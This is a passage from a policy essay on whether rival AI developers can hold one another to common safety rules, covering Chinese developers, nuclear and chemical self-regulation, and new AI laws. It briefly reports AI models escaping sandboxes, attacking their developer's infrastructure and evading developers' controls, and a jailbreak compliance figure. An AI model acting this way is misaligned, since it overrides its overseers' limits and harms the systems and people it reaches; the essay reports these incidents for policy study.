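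No signatory is known to have accused another of falling short. Until December an accusation would have been hard to make, since nothing was due. People have begun to cite the accord, but so far only to describe their own compliance or to approve of the companies' conduct. OpenAI cited it when announcing its assessors, and Clayton cited it when he linked the companies' handling of their cryptography findings to what they had promised. Alan James thought a vague obligation could gain force as others got used to judging conduct by it, although he had legal rules in mind. If one of the six has no auditor on 1 January, its rivals will be able to point to a plain breach without first arguing about what "robust" means.

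## Chinese developers and the limits of membership

The six companies that signed the White House accord and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum are all American. They could keep every promise they make to one another and still exclude the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai). Rivals that want common rules have to decide who counts as a member, a question that states once settled very badly.

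### The standard of civilisation

In the nineteenth century, European states applied their rules only to countries they considered "civilised", an idea Buzan traces in *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*. Nobody codified the criteria, but in practice Europeans judged other countries by the forms of government then common in Europe. Countries that passed could join international society, and Europeans used the failure of the rest to justify colonialism.

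China was one of the countries that failed. Under treaties that foreign powers forced on it, British and American consuls and courts tried their own nationals accused of crimes in China until 1943. Japan, which had signed similar treaties, rewrote its laws on European models and regained jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899.

The main moral criticism of the standard of civilisation is that a power could profit from declaring a country uncivilised, by taking its land or its customs revenue. Because the criteria were unwritten, the power could always find another failing. European states did not lose their own membership for waging brutal colonial wars. The term fell out of use after 1945, when self-determination opened membership to nearly all peoples, but scholars still debate whether human rights, democracy or capitalism now serves the same purpose. E-International Relations' *Civilizations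 and Global Hierarchies* argues that some standard always exists and only its character changes. That is plausible, since any society has to tell members from outsiders. The old standard was objectionable because outsiders often had no clear way to meet it and those applying it gained from excluding them.

### How American developers speak of Chinese ones

The fullest statement by an American developer is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. Anthropic wrote that democracies "must lead" in AI because the Chinese Communist Party would use the most capable models for repression and military advantage. It also criticised Chinese developers' conduct, reporting that only three of the top thirteen had published any safety test results as of 2025. It said that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American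 models.

A Chinese company can answer the complaint about jailbreaks by fixing its model, but it can't change its government. Anthropic's rules for customers depend on nationality rather than conduct. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf that since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted regions, wherever that company operates. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore would therefore be refused even if its safety practices were excellent.

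A standard based on conduct alone would divide developers differently. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute put Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in the same tier as xAI and Meta, both of which later signed the accord. In its 2026 index, the institute called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

The likeness to the nineteenth century is only partial. Anthropic publishes its reasons and supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and China is now a great power. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism is internal to a country and does not by itself threaten anyone else. This doesn't fully answer Anthropic, whose fears include hacking and military domination abroad. But Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers for customers, so it too stands to gain from its verdict.

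Some Chinese developers see only hostility. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that until recently Chinese technologists believed they shared utopian hopes and business pragmatism with their American counterparts, and that many are now furious. It quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to make frontier AI open and cheap. Other companies' models would advance even if he slacked off, Liu wrote, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". American developers give much the same reason for not slowing down, citing China.

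### What Chinese developers have promised

Only three Chinese companies signed the Seoul pledges. Zhipu signed at the start, 01.AI in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), and MiniMax later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says that the pledges' creators had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that the companies' absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

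In December 2024, a larger group of seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, made domestic commitments by signing the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Moonshot did not sign. The signatories promised to put a designated leader in charge of safety, to attack their own models in tests before each release or update, to protect data and infrastructure, and to disclose their models' limits and risks. They also promised to research dangers such as uncontrollable agents.

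AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that these commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. They do on safety teams, testing and disclosure, but the Chinese companies did not make the central Seoul promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous. They promised only to define "realistic" risk baselines.

CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI institutions, released a revised version in July 2025. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added promises to guard against misuse in high-risk areas and to cooperate internationally, but still contained no promise to halt. CAICT, the state-backed research institute that provides the alliance's secretariat, promised to follow up through disclosure and testing. The stated purpose of self-discipline is to gain the trust of "the international community" in the English text and of society in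 the Chinese text. Neither text gives one developer a claim against another. Thirteen Chinese companies signed separate commitments on AI agents in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI.

Chinese officials have also named the danger that most worries Amodei. In September, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI was showing signs of recursively improving itself. It asked whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. The committee also called innovation the first priority, so it was hardly proposing a slowdown, but the two sides recognise at least one common risk.

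### What Chinese developers have done

Disclosure has lagged far behind the promises. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), and only nine of those had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately, and the count includes many models released before any company had made such promises. Even so, companies that promised in 2024 to tell the public about risks should have a better record.

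In July 2025 CAICT released its own evaluations of fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating nine medium risk and four lower. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that most of the institute's reported results are anonymous. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it also lets them avoid answering publicly for bad results.

Chinese developers showed signs of change in late 2026. Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks that set stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. DeepSeek had never signed the Seoul pledges, whereas Zhipu had signed them but still had no framework in June. MiniMax restricted some abilities of its new M4 model after tests in which M4 broke published cryptographic schemes, escaped a sandbox and attacked the company's infrastructure. MiniMax planned to offer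 those abilities only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. Both accounts come from *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, which has reason to present Chinese companies as responsible.

MiniMax's decision looks like restraint that could cost it sales, because a rival could sell what MiniMax withheld. But officials may have wanted the same outcome. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was already considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models.

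### A line between governments

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which otherwise hardly differ.

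Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take the intrusion for an attack, and Washington could use the channel to explain. Before the summit, officials had also discussed early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But the quoted texts do not define an incident or require either side to report one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before they face an emergency.

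The line connects governments, and developers have nothing comparable. A warning from DeepSeek to OpenAI would have to go through officials or personal contacts.

Scientists have gone further than companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led, gives experts in both countries a common account of the risks. China Daily reports that the document recognised the seventeen Chinese companies' commitments and China's earlier governance framework. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also attended the Shanghai meeting where the Chinese institutions launched their 2025 framework. None of this binds a developer, but a common rule would be hard to write without some agreement on the dangers.

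### Slowing down by no more than the lead

American developers' main reason for limiting their own restraint is that Chinese developers may not share it. Amodei gave an early version of this argument in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, reasoning that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its models safe and still be ahead. In his September 2026 essay, he made the lead a limit on restraint. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that, in Amodei's view, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

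The argument holds only if Chinese developers will keep going at the same speed whatever Americans do. It also requires that the lead be measurable and hard to regain once lost, and that a Chinese lead be worse than the accidents American haste might cause.

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead over Chinese developers at "at least several months", though it said such estimates are uncertain. By July, Chinese models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). If the lead is six months, Anthropic's planned delay of about six weeks for its next model fits easily within it. Amodei wants the law to require a 90-day wait before each new generation, which could use up the whole lead in two generations if each day of waiting meant a day of lost progress. Competition from China therefore does not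 explain why American developers have slowed so little, but it could seriously constrain the law they are asking for.

The lead may also be easier to regain than the argument assumes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI. One leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore lose some months to safety work and then catch up. Parrack adds that failed training runs and forced pauses have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might add little delay. The American advantage depends on export controls continuing to work, and China might narrow the gap by pooling its chips in one project.

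Chinese developers might also slow down when American ones do, without any agreement. *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from what American models can publicly do. Suppose American developers lead by L months and delay by s months. If Chinese developers keep their pace, the remaining lead is L − s, so American developers can delay by at most L months without falling behind. If a share d of the delay passes on to Chinese developers, the remaining lead is L − (1 − d)s, and s can rise to L/(1 − d). With a six-month lead and half the delay passed on, American developers could slow by twelve months. Nobody has a good estimate of d, and *America First* calls the idea speculative. If American companies succeed in stopping distillation, d will probably fall, because Chinese developers will depend less on American releases.

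The premise about relative danger is the hardest to judge. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Chinese companies' poor disclosure gives his view some support, but the best-known escapes of 2026 involved American models. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead might provoke Beijing to act against Taiwan or American AI projects while it still can. Extending the lead to allow more caution could then cause the conflict that the lead was meant to prevent.

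### What open weights change

A company can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. If a Chinese developer releases an open model six months after an American company releases one of equal capability, the American company's safeguards will have delayed misuse by about six months. American developers therefore need Chinese cooperation on what to release at least as much as on how fast to advance.

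Open weights do make part of a common rule easier to check. Outsiders can test an open model without asking its developer, so they can verify promises about its safeguards. They have no such access to unreleased models at Anthropic or OpenAI.

The two sides also disagree about what a careful developer does. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from openness rather than barriers, and Liu worked at DeepSeek for a similar reason. They think it is dangerous for a few American companies to withhold the best models. But the two sides' practices are converging somewhat. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, as AI Safety in China noted in September, and MiniMax and DeepSeek have become more cautious about publishing weights.

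### Common rules without shared values

In the 2025 interview, Amodei said that one law could bind all the American developers, but that the United States and China were in "Hobbesian international anarchy". He was sceptical of cooperation, though he thought a treaty that made things even 10% safer would be worth having. Bull's book was largely an argument against the Hobbesian conclusion, and his pluralism does not require states to share values. Linklater describes a pluralist society as one that states form out of a shared desire to limit force. Bull conceded that the main historical societies of states had rested on a common culture, so a society without one would have less to hold it together.

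The Cold War is the best precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union rejected each other's values but still treated a rule as something they owed each other. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 their navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to meet every year to review the rules. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year led to a standing commission for questions about compliance. When the Americans complained that a radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty, Soviet officials at first claimed that it tracked objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

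Anthropic thinks talks with China have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. The history of nuclear arms control does not settle whether a large lead helps. The partial test ban of 1963 fits Anthropic's view, because the Americans then had many more warheads than the Soviets, but the missile limits of 1972 came after the Soviets had largely caught up. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place.

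Checking compliance would be harder than it was for missiles, because satellites cannot count training runs as they could silos. Anthropic's condition for a slowdown, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, was that each developer could verify that the others had stopped. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to use the new dialogue to prepare methods of verification. Narrower rules could come sooner. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes building on the two countries' agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and extending the principle to biological threats that AI makes worse.

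Cryptography may already be a subject for such a rule. At about the time MiniMax restricted M4, Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their own cryptographic findings. The Chinese and American companies had no known agreement, and each may have been acting partly for its government. But they could promise one another not to release a model able to break the encryption they all use, even if they disagree about democracy.

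## How nuclear operators and chemical makers policed themselves

American nuclear operators began inspecting one another's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and chemical makers adopted a common code after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984. In both industries, a disaster at one company had threatened the rest. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, but researchers have been able to measure the chemical one more closely.

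### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated wanted stricter government rules, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board was mostly their own chief executives.

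Joseph Rees named his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after its central idea. Another meltdown anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country, so even a well-run utility had a selfish reason to care about the worst operator in the industry.

The utilities had not been close before the accident. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and quoted Rees's description of each utility in the earlier industry as behaving like an "independent barony". The utilities came together because they shared a danger, so a lack of solidarity among AI developers today doesn't rule out a similar body.

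### Inspections, grades and a private meeting

Twenty-six utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites in 2010, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about twenty people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how staff dealt with problems. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to treat safety as ticking boxes.

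INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a yearly conference, its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every plant's grade. About 40% of plants got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others there. One described the effect as having the "whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". At dinner afterwards, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

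*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, notes that INPO had no legal authority over utilities. But the industry's mutual insurer and its federal regulator gave INPO's grades practical force. The insurer could read the grades at INPO's office and charged the best plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had ever tried. INPO also met four times a year with the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, and told it about serious problems at particular sites.

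All this was expensive. INPO had about 400 employees, matched industry pay, and had a budget of $99 million in 2010. The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller.

### Peach Bottom

Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to a 2011 presentation by Wallace. INPO established its authority in the case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. According to the National Commission's short account, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant, and INPO then criticised the company so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

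Zack Pate, then INPO's president, gave a less flattering chronology in a letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board on 11 January 1988. John Austin (1988), a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, earlier than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low" and met him privately in April 1986, after an incident involving the reactor's control rods. NRC officials were complaining too. That autumn the grade improved slightly, to a 4.

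A grade of 5 is supposed to trigger a shutdown, but INPO's first 5, given to Peach Bottom, did not. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control-room operators more professional. The engineers complained to management about the operators' behaviour and, when that failed, went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Witnesses later told the company's investigators about video games, paper-ball fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

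INPO's private pressure had therefore failed for more than two years before whistleblowers and a regulator closed the plant. INPO had more influence on what followed. At the chief executive's request, it set up a panel of five industry advisers, but in August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting them. Pate told the board committee that the company's basic approach to running reactors had not changed. In September the inspectors gave the plant another 5. When they presented their findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

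In his January letter, Pate blamed head office. Operators and plant managers had lost their posts, but apparently nobody at corporate level had been held accountable. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, and to give every director a copy. These were the people best able to force a change. By the end of the month, the company had told the NRC in writing that its management accepted "full responsibility", though it thought the letter raised no new substantive issues.

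By September 1988 Philadelphia Electric had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988). The NRC had decided to impose its largest fine ever on a utility (NRC, 1988). Its chairman, Lando Zech, would not let the plant restart until the agency was satisfied that it was safe.

This episode resembles a society in Bull's sense more closely than anything AI developers have done. Other utilities helped judge the company, and it mostly argued about where the fault lay instead of denying their right to judge. But this does not prove that the other utilities felt bound by a rule. A scandal at one plant endangered all of them, so self-interest explains their objections equally well.

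### Whether INPO made reactors safer

The National Commission reported that since the 1980s the industry had greatly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns and cut its collective radiation accident rates by a factor of six. No American plant has had another accident like Three Mile Island. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

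INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but none of this proves it, and nobody can say how much it helped. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly all companies in a concentrated industry tend to join such a scheme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. There are no similar American plants outside INPO to compare its members with. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own teams deserve "the bulk of the credit".

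INPO's secrecy has also drawn criticism. GAO found that the NRC sometimes did not issue a public safety notice if INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's reports were not public, so the public learned less. In 1993 a group associated with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader obtained what it said were confidential INPO findings and compared them with the NRC's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group concluded that the NRC had abandoned tough regulation. The NRC replied that INPO looks at more than the law requires and so finds more problems.

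Chief executives would probably resist frank grades if newspapers printed them, but outsiders cannot tell whether INPO is being frank unless they see the grades. INPO was frank in at least one case, when it gave its worst grade to a member's plant, Peach Bottom, while the plant was still running.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical makers in Canada launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association created its own version in 1989. The association had reason to worry about the whole industry's reputation, because only people living near a plant distinguished one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

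The association required its members to participate. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

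American law requires manufacturers to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which allowed King and Lenox to test the programme. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. For each plant, they added up the pounds released of each of 246 chemicals, after weighting them by toxicity:

E = Σ w × e

In this formula, e is the pounds released of one chemical and w is its toxicity weight. The weight is one divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that requires emergency action. One pound of the most dangerous chemicals therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated what each plant would normally emit given its size and type, and judged how clean it was by the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate.

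Firms with dirtier plants than expected were more likely to take part in the programme. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. Total emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, but the rate of improvement rose only among non-members.

The evidence that Responsible Care made members worse is not strong. When King and Lenox compared each firm or plant only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this method relies on companies joining or leaving, and few did after 1990. The safer conclusion is that they found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

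### Better comparisons and outside auditors

King and Lenox's comparison had another weakness. Companies that find pollution hard to cut may be more likely to join, in the hope of learning from others, and their slow progress would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

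They looked for reasons a company might join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Using such reasons, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of decline.

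The exact figure is uncertain, partly because the method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another belonging to the same company. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used a smaller sample and somewhat different measures in their earlier working paper, and found either no average effect or an increase of 7 to 9%. None of these results suggests that the average member polluted less because of the programme.

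Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants that took part. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. Good advice from competitors may be enough when a company already has a strong reason to follow it.

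The programme also seems to have protected reputations. Barnett and King found that it reduced the harm that spread from participants to the rest of the industry. This helped the companies but not necessarily the public, because members have less reason to police each other if one member's disaster hurts the others less.

In 2002 the association replaced the old codes with what its vice president for Responsible Care called a "modernized management system" (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 every member also had to get certification from an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions, although it had seemed to fix the most obvious defect.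 *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

Certification may still have helped some plants, since these results are averages. But the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, not whether its emissions were low. The audits in the White House accord have the same weakness.

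### What the nuclear scheme had

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers before 2005 | Chemical makers from 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Mostly the companies themselves | Outside auditing firms |
| What they judge | How well people run the plant | Progress in adopting management practices | Whether a management system is in place |
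| What peers see | Every plant's grade | No common grades, though executives press laggards at meetings | Whether a company has certification |
| What a laggard can lose | Standing, cheaper insurance, executives' jobs and permission to operate | Standing and, in theory, membership | Certification and, in theory, membership |
| Who stands behind the scheme | An insurer and a regulator with power to close plants | Nobody with power to enforce the codes | Auditors with no power over a plant |

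King and Lenox thought INPO worked better partly because the NRC, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could punish companies that cheated. They suggested that an effective scheme may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later named an outside threat and impartial evaluation among the features that effective schemes share.

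Certification made no measurable difference, which is discouraging for AI developers because so far they have mainly changed who inspects them. METR's staff inside Anthropic may know more about safety than a chemical auditor needed to know about pollution. But no AI developer's chief executive has to explain a bad inspection result to the heads of rival companies, and no insurer is known to charge more because of one.

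### How far the comparison reaches

Competition is the biggest difference between nuclear operators and AI developers. When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators approved. A utility in Georgia could lend its best engineers to one in Pennsylvania without losing customers to it. If OpenAI lent engineers to inspect Google's unreleased models, the engineers would learn things that could help OpenAI win business from Google. The National Commission expected a similar problem in offshore drilling, where companies guard their technology more closely than nuclear operators do.

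Competition also weakens the hostage argument. No utility could take over Peach Bottom's customers just by having better operators. But when Anthropic lost its military work in 2026, the Pentagon moved much of it to other AI models. A developer may gain from a rival's accident if customers blame only that rival, and lose if they blame AI in general. Dario Amodei urged every developer to treat the Hugging Face attack as its own, which suggests he didn't think they would all do so unprompted.

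Still, such a scheme can survive some competition. INPO continued after many American states began opening electricity generation to competition in the late 1990s. But the companies still sold the same product, electricity, and a reactor's safety procedures did not reveal the design of a future product.

Nuclear technology was also much more settled than AI is. American utilities used a few known reactor designs at fixed sites, so an inspector from one plant could usually recognise bad practice at another. AI models change within months, and embedded evaluators still have no common standards. A grade of 1 would mean little if nobody could say what a well-run AI developer looks like. But INPO also had to develop its methods, and it started inspections only after studying what it needed to inspect. AI developers could begin with familiar matters such as the security of model weights, access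 to unreleased models and the treatment of staff who report problems.

There are only a few frontier AI developers, fewer even than the 26 nuclear utilities, so it would be easier to notice who was not contributing. But every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, whereas a scheme limited to American AI developers would leave out competitors in China.

New reactor companies are now a closer comparison with AI. Dozens of them, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build unfamiliar designs quickly. Camacho reported that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself,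 according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

The NRC's chairman has defended plans for fewer government inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He calls INPO's process "way more intrusive" than his own agency's. That may be true of the established utilities, but INPO is voluntary and most of the newcomers have never built a reactor.

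## Law, government pressure and antitrust

The nuclear operators' scheme was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, but AI developers had no such regulator when they made their early pledges. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of those pledges into legal duties, and the US government has also pressed developers without passing a law. But antitrust law limits cooperation, because an agreement between rivals to slow down can amount to a cartel.

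### From published policy to legal duty

In the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators noted that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them gave the public enough information. From 1 January 2027, the Act will require large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The state's attorney general will be able to sue a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

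California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with the first state law to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. But the EU's AI Act binds every company that offers such models in Europe, and following the code is one way to show compliance with it.

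The table's California deadlines come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Its Illinois information comes from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). "Operations" are the arithmetic steps in training a model.

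| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
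| What they must publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk; full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
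| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Outside testing of most models, but no yearly audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

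The American fines matter less as a company grows. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

New York's act addresses some of the failures that followed the Seoul pledges. In Seoul, companies promised to explain changes to their frameworks, but often didn't. From January, a large developer that materially changes its framework will have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It also must not mislead anyone about whether it is following the framework, though a reasonable mistake made in good faith is a defence.

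The act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might go unreported unless the model had also deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls and had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Many incidents that have not yet hurt anyone therefore fall outside the duty to report, although such incidents are the most useful warnings.

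A bigger weakness is that each company still decides what its framework promises, so a company that fears a lawsuit over a strict promise has an incentive to make a looser one. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, though it gave other reasons and there is no evidence that the law influenced it. OpenAI keeps its compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework, which may mean that its more ambitious promises are not covered by the statutes.

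Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audits as a move from disclosure to verification. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required yearly audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Such audits should catch a company that ignores its framework, but they won't catch one whose framework requires too little, which was also the problem with certification in the chemical industry.

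SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on it. The law does not list outside evaluators, so it does not clearly protect conversations with METR like those that figured in OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October.

None of this gives one developer a claim against another. New York's act creates no private right to sue, and the state can keep incident reports from the public. If OpenAI reports an incident, Google may learn of it only through the anonymised totals that the state will publish each year from 2028. However, the act could give the companies' joint work some legal effect, because a company's framework has to describe how it incorporates "industry consensus best practices". If rivals agreed on a standard, each would have to explain publicly what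 it was doing about that standard.

### Who signed the European code

Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said other parts, especially those on copyright, were harmful to innovation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. The European Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

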